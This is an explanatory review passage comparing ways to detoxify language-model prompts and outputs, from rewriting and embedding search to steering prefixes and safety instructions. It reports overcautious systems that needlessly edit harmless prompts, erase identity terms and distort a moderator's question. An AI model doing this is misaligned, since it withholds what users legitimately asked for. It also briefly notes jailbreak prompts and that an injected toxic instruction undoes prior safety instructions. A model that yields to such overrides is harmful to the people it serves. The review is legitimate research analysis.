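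A 2024 shared task, in which competing teams rewrote the same sentences, extended the problem to nine languages. A 2025 edition added six more and used language models as judges. The automatic score in 2024 multiplied three numbers for each rewrite: a classifier's probability that it was non-toxic, its similarity to the toxic original, and ChrF, the overlap of its character sequences with a human reference, which was used to measure fluency. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (Protasov, Babakov and colleagues, 2025) compared ChrF with human ratings of the competing systems and found correlations near zero in Arabic, German, Chinese, English and Ukrainian, so one of the three factors was close to noise in those languages. ChrF gives a lower score to a fluent rewrite if its words differ from the reference. COMET models, which were developed for machine translation research and take the original,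 the rewrite and the reference as input, correlated better with the human ratings, though still weakly in German and Hindi. Protasov and colleagues also object to measuring similarity against the toxic original alone, because a good rewrite may need to change most of the words.

None of these scores measures emotion. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites*, built a dataset of 1,556 Chinese texts with rewrites that remove the abuse but keep the speaker's anger or sarcasm. In their motivating example, a customer complains rudely about a late delivery. An over-polite rewrite hides the customer's anger, so the service agent misreads the complaint. A chatbot prompted with such a rewrite would have the same difficulty.

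They tested 17 language models and sorted the rewrites by tone with a classifier. GPT-4o did best, but only 67 per cent of its rewrites had the intended neutral tone, while 18 per cent still sounded toxic and 15 per cent were too polite. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 43, 35 and 22 per cent. Scores on the standard similarity measure barely reflected these differences, with all 17 models between 92 and 96 out of 100. Annotators who compared a neutral and an over-polite rewrite of the same text judged that the neutral one better kept the writer's intent in 79 of 100 cases.

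The classifier judged 97 per cent of GPT-4o's rewrites of single sentences non-toxic, but fewer than 56 per cent of its rewrites of multi-turn dialogues. The dataset holds only about 34 such dialogues, so the second figure is rough. The difference still matters for prompt cleaning because a chatbot's prompt usually includes the earlier conversation.

To make the dataset, Wang and colleagues filtered out hate speech and checked by machine and by hand that the remaining texts were toxic and suitable for rewriting. They then had annotators review 5,132 drafts by Qwen-Max, a commercial Chinese model.

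| Annotators' decision | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Draft accepted unchanged | 482 | 9% |
| Draft corrected | 1,085 | 21% |
| Original was not toxic | 709 | 14% |
| Original was too toxic to rewrite | 2,856 | 56% |

One text in seven needed no rewriting, even after those checks. This suggests that needless edits are hard to avoid, although the share among ordinary prompts would differ. The annotators also corrected more than two thirds of the drafts they kept. They discarded over half of the texts as too toxic, so the scores apply to fairly mild abuse. A prompt cleaner cannot discard the difficult cases, so it has to rewrite them badly, pass them on or refuse.

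### When the offensive words matter to the question

In most of this research, the offensive words express the writer's own attitude, and a milder phrase can replace them. In other prompts, those words are part of the information. The invented examples below show what a rewriter might do with such prompts.

| Case | Prompt | Possible rewrite | What the rewrite loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | Why does the father in this scene call his son "a worthless idiot"? | Why does the father in this scene criticise his son? | The contempt that the question is about |
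| Victim's report | My manager calls me "a stupid cow" in meetings. Is that harassment? | My manager is impolite to me in meetings. Is that harassment? | The sexist insult, on which the answer may depend |
| Moderator's question | Does "Get back in your cage, you ape" break our rule against dehumanising language? | Does "Please leave" break our rule against dehumanising language? | The comment itself |
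| Reclaimed slur | Suggest a name for our queer book club. | Suggest a name for our book club. | The group that the club is for |
| Dialect | My brother be talking trash at practice. What should I tell him? | My brother is being rude at practice. What should I tell him? | The repetition, since "be" in African-American English marks a habit |

Rewriting damages the moderator's prompt most, because it changes the correct answer from yes to no. In the first three prompts, the writer reports someone else's words. A detector that scores words or short segments has little basis for telling an insult the writer reports from one the writer uses, so it will tend to mark both. Leaving text in quotation marks unchanged would only partly help, because many people quote without them and anyone could add them to get abuse past the rewriter.

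The evidence on rewriting poorly covers text that quotes or reports toxic language. The Chinese dataset excludes hate speech by design, though that is often what a victim or moderator needs to quote. The ParaDetox results include no separate score for quotations or reports.

In 2021, Xu and colleagues had already warned of the risk to dialect and identity terms in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, and Welbl and colleagues reported related problems the same year. Dan and colleagues cite both for the finding that detoxification can suppress identity-related language or make text less fluent and less varied. That literature mostly covers models that developers had changed during training or generation, so it does not measure prompt rewriting directly. But a rewriter that relies on a toxicity classifier has the same weakness. If the classifier gives "I am a gay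 man" a high score, the rewriter will try to remove the reference to being gay.

An average error rate can hide a much higher rate for one group of users. Suppose a rewriter wrongly edits 2 per cent of harmless prompts in standard English and 20 per cent of those in a dialect, and one harmless prompt in twenty is in the dialect. The overall rate is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 20 = 2.9 per cent, which looks acceptable, even though harmless prompts in the dialect are edited ten times as often as those in standard English. A developer would have to test each group's prompts separately to notice the difference.

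In their 2026 survey, Dan and colleagues still list over-censorship as an unresolved problem. They cite a 2025 study in which Stranisci and Hardmeier argue that filtering harmful content out of training data can make vulnerable groups even less visible in it. Dan and colleagues expect the risk to be greater in languages with little training data, where models may drift towards generic, formal or English-like text. Some systems translate a text into English, detoxify it there and translate it back, which can change the meaning at each step and lose culturally specific ways of being polite, joking or angry. People also disagree about what is toxic, partly because of their own identity and beliefs, yet many datasets reduce their judgments to a single label, so a rewriter trained on those labels applies the majority's view to everyone's prompts.

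### Rewrites that improve the answer

A changed prompt can also be a better one. People reword vague questions to get more useful answers, and prompt optimisation automates this. The software tries several wordings, has the model answer each, scores the answers and keeps the wording that did best:

x* = argmax over x′ of E[ Q(x, y) ], with y drawn from p(y | x′)

Here Q measures how well an answer serves the original request x. A wording that loses something important will tend to produce worse answers and be rejected. The rewriters described above are instead trained or selected mainly on the toxicity of x′ and its similarity to x, with no check on whether the answer still fits the question.

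DSPy, a well-known system of this kind that Khattab and colleagues introduced in 2023, searches for instructions and examples that raise a score the developer chooses. Such searches usually leave the user's words in place and change the text around them, which avoids much of the loss of meaning. Macocco and colleagues name DSPy among the techniques that might make prompting more effective against toxicity but did not test it, so its benefit for detoxification is unproven.

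The pipeline comparison suggests that even a detoxifying rewrite can improve fluency, but the evidence is weak because perplexity tracks fluency poorly. Perplexity was 41.3 for unmodified GPT2-XL, 44.6 with mask-and-fill, and 32.8 with the paraphrase pipeline, even though it edited the prompts most. A fluent paraphrase may be easier to continue than a rough original or a sentence with some words replaced. The example about Wikipedia shows that a paraphrase can read smoothly enough and still change what is being asked.

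Optimising the answer also requires a Q that measures more than toxicity, because otherwise the search would select wordings that lead to bland or evasive answers. For the moderator's question, a developer with correctly labelled comments could detect that "Please leave" produces the wrong verdict and reject that way of rewriting. Correct labels are not available in live use, so the developer has to find such errors before release, using test prompts that include quotations, reports and dialect.

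## Changing the prompt's vectors and leaving its words

A rewriter can only replace words with other words, and even a small replacement may change what the user asked. Changing the prompt's vectors allows finer adjustments. Before a language model processes a prompt, it replaces each token with a fixed vector of numbers, called the token's embedding. GPT-2 Large uses 1,280 numbers per token and Llama 3.1 8B uses 4,096, so a prompt of T tokens becomes a matrix X with T rows. The model does all further computation on these numbers. A developer who can pass in the matrix directly can therefore use rows that match no token in the vocabulary.

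A small change in X changes the next-token probabilities only slightly, but it can change the text a lot because the software picks one token at a time. Suppose the two leading candidates are an insult and a neutral word, and the model's raw score for the insult is 0.2 higher. The software divides raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. At a temperature of 0.1, the difference becomes 2, which gives the insult 88 per cent of the probability that the two words share. If a slight change in the embeddings moves the raw difference to −0.2, the insult's share drops to 12 per cent, and the rest of the continuation then usually follows a neutral word instead of an insult.

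### How TIDE searches for better vectors

Saglam and Kalogerias use this sensitivity in TIDE (Test-time Iterative Detoxification via Embeddings). Write f(X) for the continuation that the model generates from the matrix X, and h for the Perspective score. TIDE tries to reduce

Φ(X) = h(f(X)),

the toxicity of the continuation as a function of the prompt embeddings. The slope of Φ would show which way to move X, but nobody can compute it directly. Perspective returns only a score, and the drawing of tokens interrupts the chain of derivatives. TIDE therefore estimates a direction by trial, with a formula from a 2017 paper on gradient-free optimisation by Nesterov and Spokoiny:

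g = (1/N) · Σᵢ [ (Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) / μ ] · Uᵢ

Each Uᵢ is a matrix of random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and μ sets the size of the disturbance. If adding Uᵢ made the continuation more toxic, its term in the sum points along Uᵢ. If it made the continuation less toxic, the term points the opposite way. The average g thus points roughly towards higher toxicity, and TIDE moves against it. One round goes as follows:

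1. Generate and score a continuation from the current matrix and from N disturbed copies, and compute g.
2. Divide g by its length and take a step of fixed size η, so that X_new = X − η · g/‖g‖. Without this normalisation, the step size would vary widely between prompts.
3. Measure the cosine between the new matrix and the original one. If it is below a limit κ, move the new matrix back to the limit.
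4. Generate and score a continuation from the new matrix. Stop if the score is below 0.5, and otherwise start another round, up to a maximum of ten.

This simple example shows the arithmetic for a one-token prompt with a two-number embedding, X = (2, 1). It uses N = 2, μ = 0.5, η = 0.5 and κ = 0.2, and assumes the random draws lie along the axes. All the scores are invented.

| | Disturbance U | Vector given to the model | Score | Change in score, divided by μ |
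|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current prompt | none | (2, 1) | 0.70 | |
| Copy 1 | (1, 0) | (2.5, 1) | 0.55 | −0.3 |
| Copy 2 | (0, 1) | (2, 1.5) | 0.90 | 0.4 |

Then g = ½ · [−0.3 · (1, 0) + 0.4 · (0, 1)] = (−0.15, 0.20). Its length is 0.25, so the normalised direction is (−0.6, 0.8), and the new vector is (2, 1) − 0.5 · (−0.6, 0.8) = (2.3, 0.6). The first number went up and the second went down, as expected from the two scores. The cosine with the original vector is 0.98, well above the limit. If the continuation from (2.3, 0.6) scores 0.46, the search ends.

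For GPT-2 Large, Saglam and Kalogerias set N to 8, μ to 0.1 and η to 1.5. They describe TIDE as near-optimal among methods that steer through the embeddings if Φ is smooth, but acknowledge that nobody can verify this condition from scores alone. The condition looks false at low temperature. At a temperature of zero, each matrix produces exactly one text, so Φ changes only when a token changes, and its true slope is zero almost everywhere.

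TIDE can still make progress because its disturbances are large enough to cross the jumps. For a 12-token prompt on GPT-2 Large, a typical disturbance, measured over the whole matrix, has a length of 0.1 × √(12 × 1,280), or about 12.4, which is eight times the length of the step. The estimate therefore describes how toxicity varies over a wide neighbourhood of the prompt. This makes it a reasonable guide for a search, but it does not support a claim of optimality.

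### Results on GPT-2 and newer models

The main test used the 1,199 "challenging" prompts of RealToxicityPrompts, with three 20-token continuations per prompt at a temperature of 0.1. Two of the baselines, RAD and SASA, adjust the language model's next-token probabilities. RAD bases the adjustment on a trained reward model's scores for partial continuations, with a parameter β for the strength. SASA bases it on a boundary between toxic and non-toxic text in the language model's own internal vectors.

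| GPT-2 Large with | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| no change | 0.591 | 0.639 | 4.13 |
| SASA (β = 100) | 0.579 | 0.621 | 4.20 |
| DExperts | 0.527 | 0.562 | 4.18 |
| Toxification Reversal | 0.334 | 0.321 | 6.63 |
| GeDi | 0.297 | 0.250 | 7.46 |
| RAD (β = 50) | 0.209 | 0.120 | 5.50 |
| RAD (β = 100) | 0.134 | 0.046 | 7.21 |
| DeStein | 0.116 | 0.062 | 8.72 |
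| TIDE | 0.156 | 0.003 | 5.53 |

DeStein and the stronger setting of RAD have lower expected maximum toxicity than TIDE, but clearly higher perplexity. TIDE stands out most on toxicity probability, producing toxic continuations for about 4 of the 1,199 prompts, compared with about 74 for DeStein. This is partly because TIDE keeps working on a prompt until its continuation scores below 0.5, while the other methods make one attempt.

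The low temperature also puts SASA at a disadvantage. Saglam and Kalogerias explain that at low temperatures one token holds nearly all the probability, so SASA's adjustments are too small to displace it. At a temperature of 1.0, SASA cut GPT-2 Large's expected maximum toxicity from 0.912 to 0.448.

They also ran TIDE, RAD and SASA on three newer base models. The RAD columns below use the strength at which RAD's perplexity is closest to TIDE's.

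| Model | Exp. max. toxicity, unmodified | RAD | TIDE | Perplexity, unmodified | RAD | TIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.572 | 0.194 | 0.184 | 3.54 | 5.19 | 5.21 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.547 | 0.206 | 0.151 | 3.36 | 4.31 | 4.57 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.341 | 0.275 | 0.144 | 4.28 | 4.41 | 4.20 |

On Qwen3-4B, TIDE more than halved toxicity without raising perplexity. On Llama it did only slightly better than RAD, and 6 per cent of prompts still led to a toxic continuation, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 per cent on the other two models. The experiments measured quality only by perplexity, so they don't show whether the continuations still fit the prompts.

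TIDE also changes harmless prompts, since the algorithm takes a step before it first checks the score. A needless step does little harm to fluency, at least as measured by perplexity. On BOLD, a benchmark of 23,679 mostly harmless prompts, the search averaged one round per prompt, and perplexity hardly changed on any of the four models (from 4.80 to 4.77 on GPT-2 Large, for example).

### The same words, but a different input

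When Saglam and Kalogerias turned the final vectors back into tokens, they recovered the original words for every prompt in every trial, so a person reading the prompt would see no change. They conclude that each vector stays within its original token's region, and that moving within that region is enough to change what the model generates.

This is weaker evidence of preserved meaning than it may seem. Decoding presumably means looking up the token whose embedding is most similar, and in a space with a thousand or more dimensions, that can still be the original token even after the vector has changed a lot. Suppose a changed vector has a cosine of 0.2 with the embedding of "idiots" and less than 0.05 with every other embedding. It still decodes to "idiots", although it is about 78 degrees from the original vector. Prompt shift can therefore occur without being visible in the decoded text.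 A developer can read a rewritten prompt and notice a missing quotation, but TIDE changes only the vectors, so there is no new text to check. One could test for lost meaning by giving the changed vectors to an instruction-tuned model and asking it to summarise the prompt.

The angle of 78 degrees is the largest that the cosine limit permits, because TIDE uses κ = 0.2 for all four models. Saglam and Kalogerias varied the limit from 0 to 0.95 on GPT-2 Large and Qwen3-4B. As the limit became stricter, keeping the vectors closer to the user's prompt, the continuations became almost steadily more fluent and more toxic. Changing the size or number of the disturbances had no such regular effect. The cosine limit does much the same job as RAD's β, although Saglam and Kalogerias present it as an advantage over RAD that TIDE needs no explicit parameter to balance toxicity against perplexity.

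### A search guided by its own examiner

TIDE's search uses Perspective scores, and so does the evaluation, so the search can succeed by finding text that Perspective scores too low. When Saglam and Kalogerias rescored the continuations with Detoxify, TIDE still did better than RAD on all four models, but its lead on Llama (0.123 against 0.127) was even smaller than its lead on GPT-2 Large. Detoxify is not a fully independent check either, because its training data came from Jigsaw, Perspective's developer. No human raters evaluated the continuations. Saglam and Kalogerias also chose TIDE's settings using about 100 of the most toxic RealToxicityPrompts prompts, some of which may have been in the test set.

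A simpler search might reduce toxicity as much as TIDE does. On GPT-2 Large, TIDE generates and scores nine continuations per round and averaged 3.17 rounds per prompt, which makes about 29 continuations. Some of the disturbed copies probably led to a continuation with a toxicity score below 0.5 by chance, and a simpler method could return the first such continuation. Another could sample 29 ordinary continuations at a higher temperature and keep the least toxic. Without comparisons to both methods, we cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from the estimated direction and how much from generating many continuations and scoring them.

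All these attempts take time. The table gives average seconds per prompt.

| Model | TIDE, mean | TIDE, median | RAD, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.99 | 3.25 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.54 | 2.25 | 1.17 |
| GPT-2 Large | 4.42 | 1.63 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.93 | 1.96 | 1.16 |

The medians are much lower than the means because a few difficult prompts need many rounds. For the same reason, some Llama prompts must have taken well over 9 seconds. These times are for 20-token continuations. For a 500-token answer, each trial continuation would be 25 times as long, and the user couldn't see any of it until the search ended.

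At high temperature TIDE needs more samples, because a single score then depends heavily on chance. At a temperature of 1.0, Saglam and Kalogerias averaged eight continuations for each score, or 72 per round. On GPT-2 Large, expected maximum toxicity over 25 continuations fell from 0.912 to 0.324, and perplexity rose from 7.66 to 13.98. RAD at its strongest tested setting reached 0.366 with a perplexity of 12.22. On Qwen3-4B, TIDE reached 0.233, much lower than RAD's 0.481.

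Neither model produced a toxic continuation for any prompt under TIDE in this test. This is puzzling because the search stops when the average of eight scores is below 0.5. Individual continuations could still score above 0.5, yet all 29,975 from GPT-2 Large scored below it. Saglam and Kalogerias do not make clear whether they generated new continuations for this test or counted the ones that had ended the search.

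The experiments cover only base models, so they give no direct evidence about chatbots. Using TIDE also requires a model that accepts vectors as input and, once Jigsaw closes Perspective, a different toxicity scorer.

### Directions learned from prefixes

Other methods get a steering direction from a prefix, which is text or vectors placed in front of the prompt. They need no search while the user waits. Most change something the model computes after the user's embeddings, which they leave unchanged.

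A soft prompt is a prefix made of trainable vectors that correspond to no words. Niu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding*, trained one of 100 vectors on about 160,000 toxic comments while the model itself stayed frozen. With this prefix the model continues any prompt abusively. Their system, DetoxiGen, runs the model with and without the prefix at every step and combines the two sets of next-token probabilities:

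p = p_normal + α · (p_normal − p_toxic)

Suppose "idiots" has a probability of 0.30 normally and 0.60 with the toxic prefix, while "people" has 0.20 and 0.05. With α = 5, the value Niu and colleagues chose, "idiots" gets 0.30 + 5 × (0.30 − 0.60) = −1.20, which the software raises to zero, and "people" gets 0.20 + 5 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 0.95. The software then rescales the values to add up to 1. The method works at decoding time, much like DExperts with only an anti-expert, and the model that writes the answer receives the user's prompt unaltered. For GPT-2 Large, the prefix adds 128,000 parameters to the model's 774 million.

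On 10,000 non-toxic prompts, DetoxiGen lowered GPT-2 Large's expected maximum toxicity from 0.527 to 0.254 and raised perplexity only from 25.5 to 27.5. Niu and colleagues report a toxicity of 0.314 and a perplexity of 32.4 for DExperts. However, they describe their baseline results as previously reported, and the figures appear to be those published with DExperts in 2021. If so, the two methods were scored with different versions of Perspective, and part of DetoxiGen's lead may come from a version that gives lower toxicity scores.

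*Controllable Natural Language Generation with Contrastive Prefixes* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2022) steers the writing model itself with prefixes, small sets of vectors placed in front of the model's hidden representations. The prefixes for different attributes are trained together, so that each is also trained on its contrast with the others. *Language Model Detoxification in Dialogue with Contextualized Stance Control* (2023) extends the idea to replies that contain no rude word but endorse an offensive message. It combines a prefix against toxicity with one that depends on what the user wrote. In both papers, the prompt's embeddings stay the same, but the activations for the user's words change because the model attends to the prefix when it processes them.

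Toxification Reversal uses ordinary text as its prefixes and needs no training. (Tang and colleagues tested it under the name ToxicReversal.) Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Detoxifying Language Models via Toxification Reversal*, run the model twice for every new token. In the first pass it reads the prompt behind a negative prefix, which announces that the following text is toxic, and separately behind a positive one, which announces polite text. The method works on the attention heads, the parts of the model that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. For each head, it takes the difference between the two outputs at the last token, Δv = v_negative − v_positive. In the second pass the model reads the plain prompt, and the method subtracts this difference:

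v_new = v − λ · Δv

The factor λ is larger for heads where the two prefixes produce very different outputs and where v resembles the negative version. The method then rescales the vectors to their original total length. The method changes only the last token because, according to Leong and colleagues, changing earlier tokens would lead the continuation away from its context. TIDE changes those earlier tokens, so it is more important to test whether its continuations still fit their prompts.

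In Leong and colleagues' test on toxic prompts, Toxification Reversal lowered GPT-2 Large's expected maximum toxicity from 0.759 to 0.607 and raised perplexity from 11.9 to 13.8. DExperts lowered toxicity further, to 0.492, at about the same perplexity. Three human raters, however, judged Toxification Reversal less toxic than DExperts in 19 per cent of comparisons and more toxic in 9 per cent, with ties in the rest. Leong and colleagues suspect that DExperts learned patterns similar to those their automatic classifier relies on. The human evaluation had only 50 comparisons per baseline, and agreement between raters was only fair.

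That method uses the same two prefixes for every prompt. *Fine-Grained Detoxification via Instance-Level Prefixes for Large Language Models* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces FGDILP, which creates prefixes for each prompt. The model writes several continuations of the prompt, then answers yes or no to whether each one contains a given kind of toxicity, such as a threat, an insult or an attack on an identity. For each kind, the continuation with the most probable "yes" becomes a negative prefix. The least toxic continuation becomes the positive prefix. FGDILP computes a difference for each negative prefix as in Toxification Reversal, merges the differences into one vector, and subtracts it from the attention output at each step.

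On toxic prompts, FGDILP reached an expected maximum toxicity of 0.526, against 0.607 for Toxification Reversal and 0.762 for unmodified GPT-2 Large. Perplexity rose to 22.9, from 15.2 for Toxification Reversal and 13.0 for the unmodified model, and the text became less varied. The merging method greatly affects these results. When Yi and colleagues simply added the differences, toxicity fell to 0.374 but perplexity rose to 120.

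The self-assessment step is doubtful because, although Yi and colleagues report accuracies of 88 to 98 per cent on toxic prompts, the correlations between the model's judgments and the reference scores were only 0.01 to 0.18. A model would likely produce this combination if it nearly always answered "no" and most of the texts lacked the kind of toxicity in question. The selection still has some value, since the selected negative prefixes gave 0.521, compared with 0.582 for randomly chosen ones.

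FGDILP is also one of the few methods here with results on a chat model. On 526 prompts designed to get past safety training, it cut the toxicity probability of Llama-2-7B-chat from 32 to 10 per cent. But the share of exchanges that Llama Guard classified as toxic, based on the question and answer together, rose from 27.6 to 28.8 per cent, so the answers had become more polite but no safer by that measure.

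DeStein avoids the extra passes by computing its direction in advance. In *DESTEIN*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-2 Large write 10,000 texts without a prompt, kept the 500 most toxic, and asked GPT-4 to rephrase them politely. They discarded pairs whose two versions differed greatly in likelihood, because those versions might differ more in fluency than in toxicity. They also put a toxic or non-toxic cue in front of each text. The average difference between the polite and toxic versions gives one fixed vector per attention head, which DeStein adds to that head's output during generation. The change is larger for heads that better separate the two kinds of text, as measured by a simple classifier.

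| Method | Source of the direction | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| TIDE | Scores of disturbed prompts | The prompt's embeddings |
| DetoxiGen | A soft prompt trained on toxic comments | Next-token probabilities |
| Contrastive prefixes | Prefixes trained together | Activations, through added vectors in front of the prompt |
| Toxification Reversal | Two fixed text prefixes | Attention outputs at the last token |
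| FGDILP | Prefixes written for each prompt | Attention outputs at the current token |
| DeStein | Text pairs prepared in advance | Attention outputs |

The preparation makes DeStein fast. In Li and colleagues' measurements, DeStein added 14 per cent to GPT-2 Large's generation time, compared with 73 per cent for Toxification Reversal and 246 per cent for DExperts. On a test set of half toxic and half non-toxic prompts, it lowered expected maximum toxicity from 0.557 to 0.203 and raised perplexity from 27.3 to 37.8. The benefit varied considerably between models. Toxicity fell from 0.539 to 0.296 on Llama-2-7B, but only from 0.622 to 0.437 on OPT-6.7B, where perplexity doubled.

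## Adding an instruction to the prompt

A developer can also leave the user's prompt unchanged and put an instruction before it, such as "Complete the text without any toxic or offensive content." With a chat model, the instruction usually goes in the system prompt, which is text the developer writes and places before the user's first message.

Adding an instruction i leaves the user's text x unchanged, so the answer comes from p(y | i, x) rather than from p(y | x′), as it does with rewriting. The moderator who asks whether "Get back in your cage, you ape" breaks a rule therefore still gets an answer about that comment. The instruction still causes some prompt shift, because it changes how the model processes every word of x. The offensive words also stay in the context, between the instruction and the answer, and still make abuse more likely.

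An instruction's effect depends on the model. Instruction-tuned models have learned to follow instructions. A base model continues the instruction as it would any other text, so the instruction helps only to the extent that requests for politeness tend to precede polite text on the web.

### Self-debiasing

In 2021, when researchers worked mostly with base models, Schick, Udupa and Schütze proposed the opposite kind of instruction. Their method, self-debiasing, puts a sentence in front of the prompt that announces hateful or disrespectful text, then lowers the probability of the tokens that this sentence favours. The model runs twice for every new token, once on the plain prompt x and once on d(x), the prompt with the announcement. For each candidate token w, the method computes

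Δ(w) = p(w | x) − p(w | d(x))

and changes the probability of w to

p_new(w | x) ∝ α(Δ(w)) · p(w | x), where α(Δ) = 1 if Δ ≥ 0, and α(Δ) = exp(λΔ) if Δ < 0.

The constant λ sets the strength, and the software rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the probability of "idiots" rises from 0.30 after the plain prompt to 0.60 after the announcement, while that of "people" falls from 0.20 to 0.05. With λ = 10, the plain-prompt probability of "idiots" is multiplied by exp(−3), or about 0.05, and drops to 0.015. "People" stays at 0.20. The share of "idiots" in the two words' combined probability falls from 60 per cent to 7.

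Because Δ is a difference, not a ratio, the method has little effect on rare words. A slur whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01 after the announcement becomes ten times as likely, but its Δ is only −0.009, so at λ = 10 it loses just 9 per cent of its probability. A larger λ suppresses such words more, but it also penalises harmless words that happen to be slightly more common in abusive text.

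DetoxiGen and Toxification Reversal later used the same contrast between a plain and a toxic context. All three methods need access to the model's probabilities or internal vectors, which a plain safety instruction does not require.

### Instructions compared with fine-tuning and steering

Macocco and colleagues compared plain instructions with fine-tuning and three kinds of activation steering. They used four models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version: Qwen3 with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and SmolLM3 with 3 billion. The two tasks were to make the model write about a given subject, such as carrots, and to reduce toxicity on TET, a set of prompts designed to provoke toxic answers.

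| Method | Material used for detoxification |
|---|---|
| Instruction | One of ten safety instructions, drawn at random for each prompt |
| Fine-tuning | 455 highly toxic openings with harmless continuations |
| Steering (ITI, CAA and Linear AcT) | 356 toxic and 379 non-toxic texts, used to find a change to the model's internal vectors |

Some instructions list forbidden content, such as racist or sexist language. Others only describe the desired tone, for example that of a wise and peaceful person like Gandhi.

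A larger language model, OLMo 2 32B, graded the toxicity of each answer as explicit (0), implied (1) or absent (2). Human raters gave the same grade as the model to 172 of 200 answers and differed by one point on the other 28, so the grades seem reliable enough for a ranking.

Instructions and fine-tuning were better than all three steering methods at adding a subject, and the text was also more fluent. They were worse than all three at removing toxicity, often by a wide margin. The paper plots these scores without listing their values. *AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark, had found that prompting could match or beat steering, but Macocco and colleagues conclude that this holds only for adding a concept.

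A likely reason is that mentioning a word in a prompt can easily make it more probable. "You are an expert on carrots" puts the word "carrots" in the context, which makes the model more likely to produce it, largely through ordinary next-token prediction. An instruction against racist and sexist language also mentions what it is meant to prevent, and the user's prompt then adds actual abuse. Comparing the instructions that list forbidden content with those that describe only the desired tone would partly test this explanation, but Macocco and colleagues report only the average over all ten instructions.

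The result for fine-tuning is less certain because its settings were chosen on the task of adding a subject. Different settings might have removed more toxicity.

Steering barely moved instruction-tuned models towards the chosen subject, and most of their answers looked the same as without steering. It still reduced toxicity on these models, but less than on base models. Steering also became less effective as the models grew, while instructions became better at adding a subject. The advantage of steering over a safety instruction may therefore be smaller on large chat models, which are the ones most people use. This remains uncertain because the largest model in the study had only 14 billion parameters.

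The study also does not show how a safety instruction affects fluency. Its fluency grades come from the task of adding a subject, partly because the TET prompts made the text monotonous and unnatural even before any intervention. Perplexity is not a substitute for those grades, because it did not track fluency in this study.

### Safety instructions for reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, may respond differently to a safety instruction. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Five were ordinary instruction-tuned models, and ten were reasoning models made by fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, by reinforcement learning with a method called GRPO, or by distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a stronger one.

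The models continued about 1,200 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts under different system prompts. The neutral system prompts contained little more than "You are a helpful assistant." The non-toxic ones prohibited toxic or offensive content, in some cases even if the user requested it. The table gives the Perspective scores of the final answers as percentages, averaged over the models in each group. The last column is calculated from the other two.

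| Models | Neutral system prompt | Non-toxic system prompt | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 17.7 | 13.5 | 24% |
| Reasoning, fine-tuned | 41.9 | 40.9 | 2% |
| Reasoning, GRPO | 31.4 | 20.9 | 33% |
| Reasoning, distilled | 20.3 | 13.8 | 32% |

The instruction reduced toxicity by a quarter to a third in three of the groups, but hardly at all in the fine-tuned reasoning models. A developer who adds reasoning by fine-tuning therefore cannot assume that an old safety instruction still works.

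Kini and colleagues conclude that both fine-tuning and GRPO weaken the effect of the instruction, but their figures support this only for fine-tuning. The GRPO models were more toxic without the instruction, but adding it removed a larger share of their toxicity than it did for the ordinary models.

Comparisons between the groups are also rough because their models differ in size. The GRPO models had at most 4 billion parameters, while the fine-tuned group included one with 14 billion. The toxicity scores don't show how a model avoided abuse, since a refusal can score as low as a polite continuation.

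### Repeating the instruction

If one instruction leaves some toxicity, the developer can have the model revise its own answer. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, tested this with Zephyr-7B, an instruction-tuned model, on RealToxicityPrompts. The procedure was as follows:

1. The model reads the prompt with an instruction to complete it with non-toxic content.
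2. It then reads the whole exchange again, followed by an instruction to evaluate the toxicity of its completion and write a less toxic one.
3. Step 2 repeats until there have been ten rounds.

Toxicity fell at first and levelled off within six rounds on average. In a multiple-choice test of social bias, the first round gave the best result, perhaps because choosing an option is simpler than writing a sentence.

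Liu and colleagues attribute the levelling-off to changes inside the model. They trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments and used it to find a direction in the model's internal vectors that represents toxicity. Over the rounds, these vectors moved away from toxicity and then settled, and the model's uncertainty about its output fell. A second classifier used the change in the vectors between two rounds to predict whether uncertainty had risen or fallen, with 83 per cent accuracy. This accuracy is hard to interpret because the paper does not say how often uncertainty fell. If it fell in 80 per cent of the pairs of rounds, always guessing "fell" would be nearly as accurate.

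A simpler possible explanation is that the completions stop changing because the model is copying itself. The context in every round includes the model's earlier completions, and language models tend to repeat text in their context. Measuring how much each completion overlaps with the previous one would help to tell the two explanations apart.

Repeating safe instructions doesn't give lasting protection either. When Liu and colleagues inserted an instruction to be more toxic in rounds 2, 5 and 8, the internal vectors moved sharply towards toxicity each time, however many safe instructions had come before. This result does not fit their description of the safe instructions' effect as "irreversible". It also suggests that a user who can add text after the developer's instruction may be able to undo its effect.

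Six rounds also produce six completions, and the user sees only the last. Like Saglam and Kalogerias with TIDE, Liu and colleagues do not compare their procedure with sampling the same number of completions and keeping the least toxic, so it is unclear how much the revision itself helps.

### Instructions in deployed systems

Mistral has offered an API setting that inserts a fixed safety instruction before the conversation. Anthropic described a conditional version in 2025. If a classifier detects that a user may be trying to generate spam or malware, for example, Anthropic can automatically add instructions to Claude's system prompt to steer the response. These examples concern misuse rather than rude language, but the same mechanism could add an instruction about tone.

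Adding the instruction only when a classifier flags the conversation limits its side effects. In the earlier example of a service with 10,000 prompts, a classifier as accurate as the rewriter would add the instruction to only 690. Adding it by mistake to 490 of those would also do less damage than needlessly rewriting them, because the model would still receive what the users wrote.

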